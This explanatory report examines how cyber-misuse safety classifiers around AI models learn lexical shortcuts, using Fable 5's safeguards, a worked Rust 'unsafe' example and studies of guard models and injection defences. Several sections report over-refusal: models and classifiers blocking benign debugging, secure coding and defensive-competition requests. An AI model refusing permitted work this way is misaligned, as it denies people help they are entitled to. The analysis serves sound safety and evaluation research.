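# Lexical shortcuts in cyber-misuse classifiers and how to detect them

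## What a cyber-misuse classifier decides

A cyber-misuse classifier is a machine-learning model that screens the traffic between a user and an AI system and decides whether to block it as potential help for a cyberattack. AI companies run such classifiers alongside their most capable models because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can often also help somebody break into it. The classifier should judge a request's purpose, but it has only the text, and defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary. "Exploit", "payload" and "vulnerability" appear in security patch notes as readily as in intrusion plans. A classifier that learns to react to such words instead of the purpose behind them is using a lexical shortcut. It will block harmless work that contains those words, and it may let through harmful work that does not.

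Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published what its cyber classifiers should and should not block, so outsiders can compare their intended behaviour with what they actually do. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos went to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, and Fable went to the general public with classifiers around it. The arrangement was still in place two upgrades later, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented a single model under two names. The safeguards therefore separate the public version from the restricted one, and an overcautious classifier blocks legitimate requests from ordinary users.

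### From text to a decision

A cyber-misuse classifier checks more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can cause a block. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the classifier may check thousands of lines of source code, comments and error messages along with the ten-word request. The classifiers also check the model's reply and can cut it off partway through.

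In outline, a classifier turns all this into a number, a harm score, which one can picture as running from 0 to 1. The developer chooses a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system blocks the exchange, and otherwise the user never notices the check. (Fable's system divides the decision between a probe that screens all traffic and a second classifier that examines whatever the probe escalates.)

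A blocked request can still get an answer. On Fable 5 and 5.1, the system by default passes a blocked cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, tells the user, and labels the answer with that model's name. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has the same fallback. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to the weaker model. Developers using Anthropic's API receive a stop signal unless they have configured a fallback.

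For someone doing harmless work, this is less disruptive than a refusal, but it still has drawbacks. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, and switching back may set off the same check because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8's own safety systems can also block the request. The user also loses the stronger model's skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model performed at nearly the level of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired across all the cyber capability tests and the weaker model did the work.

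### Where the training examples come from

Developers write a constitution for the classifier, a set of rules in ordinary language that describe what it should block and what it should allow. In the general method, a language model then writes example requests and replies for each rule. Each example gets its label, "block" or "allow", from the rule it was written for. The classifier learns its decision rule from many such examples and uses it to predict the label of text it has never seen.

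Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one round of this work on a related classifier, which screens for help with biological weapons. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe in detail which benign uses to allow, with comments from internal and external experts. They then created training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and confirmed that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content ("dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders, or in biology to both weapon-makers and doctors). Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Some of that drop presumably came from the decision to allow more and some from the classifier getting better at telling similar requests apart, but the figure does not separate the two.

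Anthropic says it modelled its approach to the cyber classifiers on the same family of "constitutional classifiers", but it describes a different starting point. Staff sourced a dataset of exchanges that violated the policy, altered them to resemble the evasion attempts that most worried the company, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated testers. They weighted the data toward long agentic tasks, which the company says make widespread abuse possible. Unfortunately, Anthropic doesn't describe the harmless examples, and a classifier learns how much weight to give a word from the contrast between harmful and harmless examples.

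### Four categories of cybersecurity work

In July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of use that Fable 5's cyber classifiers learn to distinguish. Each includes activities that sound innocent out of context.

| Category | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Two harmless-sounding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all requests | Obfuscation (making code hard to read); packing (compressing a program so that its contents stay hidden until it runs) |
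| High-risk dual use | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors | Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws); security assessments of payment systems |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction | Listing the services that a network offers publicly; testing the encryption protocol TLS for research |
| Benign use | Allow | Debugging; translating code into more secure languages |

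The ranking depends on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that every security skill is dual use to some degree, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It reserves the top category for activities that help attackers far more than defenders, are overtly criminal, or contribute to a very high degree of harm. Ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems are clear examples. The high-risk dual-use category includes much of security professionals' ordinary work, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. Legitimate and criminal activities in this category differ in who does the work and what authorisation they have, and a request often contains no reliable evidence of either.

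No list of words could reproduce these boundaries. Writing or debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign, as is debugging other software. The word "vulnerability" can appear in requests from three of the four categories. Fixing a simple or already identified vulnerability is benign, finding one that other models or tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and finding one that other widely available models would not easily find is high-risk. A classifier that attached a fixed penalty to the word "malware" would correctly flag someone writing ransomware, but it would also wrongly flag an incident responder reverse engineering it.

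The boundaries also change over time. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, because Anthropic considers that more commonly an offensive technique. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar rule for two other models, under which exploit generation, binary scanning and penetration testing may trigger a fallback but scanning source code should not. Whether a block is a mistake therefore depends on the model and the date. An evaluator who tests Fable 5.1 against the July categories will score some requests wrongly.

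Anthropic has classed secure coding and debugging as benign throughout. It does not intend the classifiers to block them and regards any blocks in this category as likely false positives. However, SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, a report from the launch in June, relays security researcher Matt Suiche's complaint to TechCrunch that even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. This is one second-hand anecdote and doesn't show how often the problem occurred. Anthropic provided stronger evidence later that month, when it acknowledged that an improved classifier, trained to close a gap, would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

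### Errors, thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a block on a request that the policy allows. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier lets through. Each has a rate:

- false positive rate = allowed requests that the classifier blocks ÷ all allowed requests
- false negative rate = harmful requests that the classifier misses ÷ all harmful requests

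Because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, a low false positive rate can still produce many false positives. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with a false negative rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 2% blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 95% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires changing the scores so that harmful requests score further above harmless ones.

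Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. The company's diagrams place requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with the classifier's boundary well inside the benign end. Anthropic writes that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but defended the choice as necessary to make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign requests.

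Anthropic has used "false positive" in two ways. One definition covers any benign prompt that the classifier blocks, including those it blocks by design. The other covers uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which can yield a smaller count for the same classifier on the same traffic. The term is hard to apply to low-risk dual-use requests, because the company is not very worried about them but still blocks a large fraction. Under the written policy, blocking a benign task such as debugging is a false positive, whatever the reason for the block.

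### Shortcuts and the word "unsafe"

A classifier's score, drawn as a line from benign to harmful, may track something other than danger. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when the data change, because it relies on something other than the property the developer cares about. A lexical shortcut relies on the presence of particular words or code tokens (the smallest meaningful units of a program, such as keywords and names). If nearly every harmful example in a dataset contains "payload" and few harmless ones do, a classifier can perform well on that dataset by looking for "payload". It will then misclassify text from a web developer who uses the word for the contents of an ordinary message between two servers.

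A wide safety margin makes such a shortcut block more harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a debugging request should score 0.1 and that one word in it adds 0.4. At a threshold of 0.8, the request still passes. At a threshold of 0.4, the system blocks it, and the user can't tell this block from one the developer intended.

The Rust keyword `unsafe` is a good test case because it sounds alarming to anyone who does not know the language. Rust's compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, a common source of security flaws. Some legitimate work needs operations that the compiler cannot check, and programmers mark the code that does this work as `unsafe`. *I wouldn’t want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2023) lists five additional operations that the keyword permits: dereferencing a raw pointer (reading or writing at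 a memory address that the compiler has not vetted), calling functions that are themselves marked unsafe, implementing unsafe traits (interfaces whose guarantees the programmer must uphold), accessing or changing mutable static variables (data that the whole program shares), and reading the fields of a union (one piece of memory that can hold different types of data). Other protections still apply, including the borrow checker, which enforces Rust's rules on which code may use a piece of memory. Programmers need `unsafe` whenever Rust code calls a library in another language such as C, and it is routine in low-level software. An earlier study that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite found it in 23.9% of the packages in Rust's central public repository. Automatic translation from C into Rust also leaves `unsafe` fragments, so the keyword can appear when someone translates code into a more secure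 language, a task that Anthropic lists as benign. Researchers have traced many security vulnerabilities to `unsafe` code, so a reviewer has good reason to look there first. But the keyword shows only where the programmer has taken over responsibility from the compiler, not what the programmer means to do.

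## How training makes a word stand in for intent

A misuse classifier learns from labeled texts, without starting from a definition of intent. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights until its predictions match the labels, so it can use any feature that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to intent. Some of these features enter the data by accident, through the habits of the people who wrote the examples. The best-documented cases come from language research far removed from security.

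### Clues the writers leave behind

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves its truth open (neutral). Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal very little about the label.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each worker saw an image caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. The classifier was fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection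 of words and adjacent word pairs. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test items, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied source texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for guessing.

The workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. They contradicted captions by negating something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity. They wrote sentences that had to be true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged these shortcuts. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence added that the dogs were running "to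 catch a stick". Workers then wrote many sentences that followed the same patterns, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts.

This can happen even when every label is correct. For example, a sentence about a sleeping cat does contradict a caption about a running dog. The problem is in the mix of examples, so a developer who checks labels one at a time will not find it.

Classifiers that saw both sentences benefited from the artifacts too. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that their caption-blind classifier had answered correctly and those it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may exist because the second group was harder in other ways, but the overall score of 86.5% clearly overstated how well the model handled items without an easy clue. (Withholding part of the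 input has since become a standard way to look for artifacts.)

People who write examples for a cyber-misuse classifier are prone to the same habits. Someone writing a request that breaks a rule on malware will readily use "payload" and "exploit". Someone writing a harmless request may think of a spreadsheet or a web page, and much less often of a kernel driver. Even if every label is correct, a classifier can then predict the labels from the vocabulary.

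### When a language model writes the examples

Developers now get much of their training text from language models, and this text can contain more artifacts than text from crowd workers, even though models do not tire or cut corners as crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b to produce three new versions of part of the corpus. When they repeated the caption-blind test with BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, it reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the model-written versions, against 72% on the human original.

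The clues were also cruder in the model-written datasets. A simple word-counting classifier needed only ten words to exceed 60% accuracy on each of them, but with ten words it barely beat guessing on SNLI. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurred more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4-written training set of 133,629 pairs. Llama reused "someone" and "catch" from the sample neutral sentence in the prompt, much as the crowd workers had. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on the other models' sentences, so mixing several generators would not necessarily remove the problem.

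A check of label quality would not have revealed a problem with GPT-4's output. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Their results come from 2023 models and unfiltered output. A careful developer would filter the output, but would need to check for repeated wording as well as wrong labels.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a related pattern in training data for guard models, which are classifiers that screen a language model's traffic. It audited datasets for guards that judge replies. In two of them, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, a reply to a harmful prompt was almost always labeled "unharmful" if it contained a refusal phrase. This is probably because developers often generate the replies with safety-trained models, which usually avoid harm by refusing. A third dataset, Aegis2, lacked the imbalance because its developers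 had added other kinds of safe reply. A classifier trained on imbalanced data can learn to treat refusal phrases as evidence of safety, so lexical shortcuts can cause missed harm as well as false alarms. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found a similar problem in fine-tuning data for models that read both images and text, where certain words in users' questions were strongly associated with the safety labels.

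A classifier trained on requests generated from a constitution can also learn what generated text looks like instead of what the policy forbids. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model by the company Astroware, generated prompts tend to be uniform in grammar, overly explicit and unlike real traffic. Many synthetic safety datasets also contain too few harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, according to the report. In its arson example, "accelerant" and "pour pattern" belong in an arsonist's request, but fire investigators also use these terms every day. A generator asked only for harmful examples will leave out the investigators' requests.

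The harmless half of the training data therefore matters as much as the harmful half. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the method Anthropic modelled its cyber classifiers on, compared training with and without harmless examples generated from a constitution, or set of written rules. Both versions included a fixed set of ordinary benign text. Adding the generated examples improved the classifier significantly, because it learned from them the boundary between permitted and prohibited chemistry. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists spurious correlations and dependence on synthetic training data among the pitfalls of security research on language models. Constitution-based training is exposed to both, to a degree that depends on which harmless examples the developer requests.

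### Why training settles for the clue

An artifact in the data makes a shortcut possible but does not guarantee that a model will learn it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why models often do in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort decision rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fit only the training examples, while others also work on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts and the intended rule both belong to the second group, so they look identical until the model is tested on data from a different source.

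Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned each object's position and ignored its shape, which was possible because both predicted the label equally well in the training pictures.

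Networks favour the easier rule partly because training corrects them less as their error shrinks. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that has learned nothing gives a harmful request's correct label a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69. If one word lets it raise that probability to 0.94, the error drops to 0.06. The request then produces only small corrections, so it does little to teach the classifier about purpose. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor, and that standard training algorithms also favour simple functions.

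A network's design can prevent some shortcuts. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have solved the star problem by location. Text classifiers have no similar protection against relying on words, because words are their input.

Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a classifier more knowledge to draw on, but does not reliably prevent it from relying on shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo-2 language models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters learned to associate grammatical patterns with subject areas, and that this association sometimes overrode what a prompt meant. A list of suspicious words would miss this shortcut because it depends on sentence structure.

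### Measuring how much a word gives away

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard for when a word counts as an artifact. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. If two labels are equally common, each label should have exactly a 50% chance given any word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader considers the whole sentence.

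They then model how writers break the condition. Put in terms of misuse data, suppose a writer draws examples from a balanced pool, but discards a benign example that contains a certain word with probability *r*. For every harmful example with the word, 1 − *r* benign ones survive. The harmful share among examples with the word is then

P(harmful | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

At *r* = 0 the share is one half, and as *r* approaches 1 the word becomes a perfect predictor. The result is the same if nobody discards examples on purpose but the writer doesn't think of benign uses of "payload". The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not change the share.

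To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each one:

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those examples with the label in question, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. The result is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so a few will reach high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a high threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. With two balanced labels, a word that appears in 100 examples reaches this threshold if 75% of them share a label, while a word that appears in 10,000 examples needs only 52.5%.

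This makes the test sensitive to common words that are only weakly associated with one label. In SNLI, it flagged "for" and "to" as signs of the neutral label and "there" as a sign of entailment, along with more obvious words such as "nobody" and "sleeping". A developer who looks only for alarming vocabulary would miss words like "for" and "there".

### Whether the model uses the clue

A word's high z-statistic describes the data, not how a trained model uses the word. Gardner and colleagues tested models' use of such words by presenting single words with no context. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the model's probability for the associated label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the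 rise was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, and a model might treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, edited suspected clues out of full sentences while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears as when it does not. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten features they tested, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples, relied on six. In a separate test on sentiment data, they found no feature that the model relied on. Two developers could therefore train on identical data and end up with different trigger words, and an audit of the data can only identify words that a model might rely on.

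Evidence closer to security is harder to interpret. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied language models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Like this report, they describe the failure as learning the probability of an attack given a word instead of assessing the threat. They tested the models on 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original Llama-3-8B refused none. It refused 43 after training with one defence, StruQ, and 15 after training with another, SecAlign.

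Li and Zhao's result is consistent with a lexical shortcut but does not isolate one, because it includes no comparison with versions of the same text that lack the security terms. In the same paper, SecAlign refused 47% of the time at the first step of ordinary agent tasks, before it had seen any planted trigger phrase, and StruQ produced unusable output 69% of the time. A model that damaged may refuse technical documentation for reasons unrelated to the words in it.

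Safety models vary in how much they rely on lexical shortcuts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The Granite model wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Training often produces lexical shortcuts, but developers can avoid at least those that a given test covers.

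### A worked example with `unsafe`

No published measurement links a deployed classifier's blocks to Rust's `unsafe` keyword. In April 2026, SC Media relayed complaints that the classifier on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged ordinary software development, with more than 30 reports on GitHub that month of seemingly benign requests being blocked. These complaints do not identify a word as the cause, and Anthropic's deliberate safety margin could account for some of the blocks on its later models. The case of `unsafe` is therefore a hypothesis, and the figures below are invented to show only how the fault could arise.

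Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign requests. Many of the harmful requests involve memory flaws in low-level code, and 300 contain the Rust keyword `unsafe`. Many of the benign requests involve Python or JavaScript, but few involve Rust, and only 20 contain `unsafe`.

| | Training data | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are harmful | 50% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
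| Harmful requests that contain `unsafe` | 3% | 3% |
| Benign requests that contain `unsafe` | 0.2% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 3 |
| P(harmful given `unsafe`) | 94% | about 0.03% |

In the training data, 300 of the 320 requests with the keyword are harmful, or 94%. Gardner and colleagues' formula gives a z of (0.9375 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 320), or about 15.7, three times the threshold they set for SNLI. If the dataset were ten times larger but built the same way, the share would stay at 94% and z would rise to about 49.

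The likelihood ratio is the keyword's frequency among harmful requests divided by its frequency among benign ones. In the training data it is 3% divided by 0.2%, or 15. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that a request is harmful before checking for the keyword gives the odds that it is harmful once the keyword is found. Those starting odds are even in training, so the result is 15 to 1, which is the same 94% as before.

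In real traffic, harmful requests are rare, and Rust programmers are far more common than in the training data. The ratio falls to 3, and the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance that a request containing the keyword is harmful. Out of a million requests, 3 harmful ones and 9,999 benign ones would contain it.

Most of the fall from 94% to 0.03% comes from the rarity of harmful requests. Even if the ratio had stayed at 15, the probability would have been about 0.15%. Rarity lowers the odds for every request by the same factor, so a developer can allow for it when choosing a threshold. The wrong ratio is the real fault because it ranks requests containing `unsafe` above others that are just as harmless, and no single threshold can correct that ranking.

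Suppose the debugging request from the earlier threshold example scores 0.1 before the classifier counts the keyword. A simple classifier that multiplies the odds by 15 would raise the score to 0.63, enough for a block at the lower threshold of 0.4. With the correct ratio of 3, the score would be 0.25 and the request would pass. A neural network combines evidence in more complicated ways and might give the keyword more or less weight than this. In either case, the error comes from roughly 80 missing examples, because a benign set that matched real traffic would have contained the keyword 100 times instead of 20.

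### Why a held-out test misses the fault

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the classifier on it afterwards. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it misses a shortcut because a random split reproduces the same imbalance in both parts.

In the invented example, a test set of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign requests would contain the keyword about 60 times in the first group and 4 times in the second. A rule that blocked every request with `unsafe` would be right in 60 of 64 cases. It would add 4 false positives among the 2,000 benign requests, or 0.2%, which few developers would investigate. In deployment, the same rule would block 1% of benign requests. These blocks would affect a small group of people, since a programmer whose project contains the keyword may send it with every request that includes the file. Removing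 the shortcut might also lower the test score, because the classifier would lose an easy way to catch those 60 harmful items.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much random splits can inflate the scores of malicious-prompt classifiers. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. With random splits, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, meaning the classifier ranked such a pair wrongly about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%. For three other models, the AUC dropped by between 8 and 16.5 points.

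One of the benign datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, while one that had never seen Enron emails flagged 17.4%, although the two figures come from somewhat different samples. Harmless text of an unfamiliar kind caused far more errors than the usual test had shown.

Shortcuts are one possible explanation, and Fomin found signs of them. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising a prompt's source often gave away its label, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. However, when he removed 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and new datasets may also contain attacks that are harder to recognise. His result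 shows that a near-perfect score on a random split is weak evidence of performance on text from other sources, but not which words, if any, cause the gap.

### When a word is real evidence

So far, any link between a word and a label has counted as suspect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost every word has such a link and that most of these links are harmless. He imagines short reviews with a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review, so the two words are equally suspect by Gardner and colleagues' standard. But replacing "delicious" with "greasy" would reverse the sentiment, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change it.

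The word "delicious" would be uninformative only in a dataset where reviewers wrote "was not delicious" as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein shows that even in his tiny grammar, all the words become uninformative only when every such proportion balances exactly, which will almost never happen in real language. Even in the balanced dataset, where "delicious" by itself would not help a classifier, changing the word would still change the correct answer. A statistical test cannot separate these cases, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which links between words and labels are spurious.

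The objection applies to the invented `unsafe` data. If the benign examples had matched real traffic, the keyword would have appeared in 300 harmful and 100 benign requests. The z-statistic would still have been 10, far above the threshold, even though the dataset represented real traffic correctly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports Eisenstein's objection to treating all correlations alike, and goes further by arguing that words on which the label really depends are the more common kind in language tasks. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing away every correlation would therefore discard meaningful signal along with the artifacts.

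Eisenstein's objection seems right within its scope, and it matters a great deal for misuse classifiers. A request to write ransomware becomes harmless if "backup software" replaces "ransomware", so a classifier has to use the word there. In a request to summarise a news story about ransomware, the same substitution doesn't affect whether the policy allows the request. The classifier should therefore learn how the word combines with the rest of the request.

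A classifier relies on a word in error when adding or removing that word, with the rest of the request unchanged, changes the classifier's decision but not the label the policy assigns. Contrast sets test for this. A link between a word and a label is also suspect if it exists only because of how the data was collected, since it will fail once the classifier is used on other data. For example, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions.

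In the invented deployment, `unsafe` is more common in harmful requests, so a classifier that can detect little else will make fewer errors overall if it gives the keyword its proper weight than if it ignores it. But the ratio of 3 is an average over all requests with the keyword. Once a classifier has identified that a user wants to fix a compiler error in a graphics library, the keyword should add almost no evidence of harm, because Rust libraries of that kind routinely contain it.

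How much a developer should rely on the average therefore depends on what the system does next. In a system like Fable 5's, a probe that uses little compute could reasonably send a request to the second classifier based on a weak clue. If the second classifier also blocks the request because of the keyword, a programmer can't get help with work that the policy allows, and the extra computation hasn't improved the decision.

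## What has been measured in cybersecurity requests

Researchers have counted AI systems' refusals of harmless cybersecurity requests since at least 2024, but they have learned much less about which words, if any, cause them. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a test suite from Meta, proposed measuring a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests on a risky subject that a model refuses. It tested models on harmless prompts about cyber defence and other security topics that a language model might classify as malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B, a model for writing code, refused 70%. The paper reports this rate alongside how often each model complied with requests to help with attacks, because a model that never refuses anything has a false refusal rate of zero.

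The 70% figure shows that CodeLlama-70B was overcautious on these prompts, but not why. It may have learned to avoid particular words or the whole subject of security. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the model on comparable requests without the suspicious words.

### Requests from a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared requests with and without such words, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the exercise was sanctioned and defensive, the study counts every refusal as a mistake. It examined replies from three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, not the decisions of a separate classifier.

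The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues then searched the requests for eleven terms: "exploit", "payload", "shell", "bypass", "crack", "brute", "dump", "pivot", "c2" (command and control, an attacker's channel to a compromised machine), "obfuscate" and "evasion". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one term and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

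Refusal rates also differed by task. System hardening (closing off weak settings) had the highest rate, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). The models refused no log analysis requests. The paper gives no counts per task, so 43.8% could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16 requests.

We would expect this pattern if the models relied on lexical shortcuts, but the study's method of detecting refusals could have produced some of it. A program searched each reply for set phrases and counted a single match as a refusal. The phrases included "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might well appear in a complete and useful answer about a suspicious file. Useful answers to questions about malware and exploits probably contain such phrases more often than answers to questions about log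 files, so the program may have wrongly counted more of them as refusals.

Three of the authors checked the refusal detector by labelling 200 replies. The detector had marked 50% of them as refusals, the authors' majority vote marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. The authors therefore rejected 35 of the detector's 100 refusals and found 5 that it had missed. They conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. That doesn't follow if the sample was unrepresentative, and the detector marked only 12.2% of the full dataset as refusals. If it was also wrong about 35% of the replies it marked there and 5% of the rest, correcting the errors would remove about 102 refusals and add about 105. The overall rate would barely change, but many of the refusals would be for different requests. The study does not report the detector's errors separately for requests with and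 without the eleven terms.

### Whether the requests were matched

The 30.5% and 11.2% figures come from different requests about different problems, although Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without the eleven terms as "semantically equivalent" to those with them. A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something more sensitive than a student who wants help with a firewall rule. The study's design partly creates this overlap between words and tasks, because "exploit" is both one of the eleven terms and one of the words that place a request in the vulnerability assessment category.

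The paper's appendix section on causal evidence says that the authors rewrote refused prompts to remove offensive terms. But the rewriting instruction they print removes only claims of authorisation and requires the rewriting model to keep any offensive terminology. They report no refusal rate for prompts rewritten without the terms. The study therefore shows that the terms and refusals occur together, but not how many refusals the terms caused.

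The evidence on claims of authorisation has similar gaps. The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the others. When the authors rewrote refused prompts to remove these phrases, the rate fell to 13.7%. But a language model may answer a prompt it previously refused even if the wording is unchanged, and the study doesn't report a second attempt with the original wording. If the authors retried only refused prompts, the rate could not have risen. The one rewrite they print also changed other phrases.

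The highest rate in the study, 50.0%, is for requests with both a listed term and a claim of authorisation. The published percentages imply that this group contained only about 10 requests, of which the models refused 5. With so few, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 19% and 81%. (Why a model might reasonably discount such claims is a separate question, since anyone can make them.)

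### A strong word effect with a low AUC

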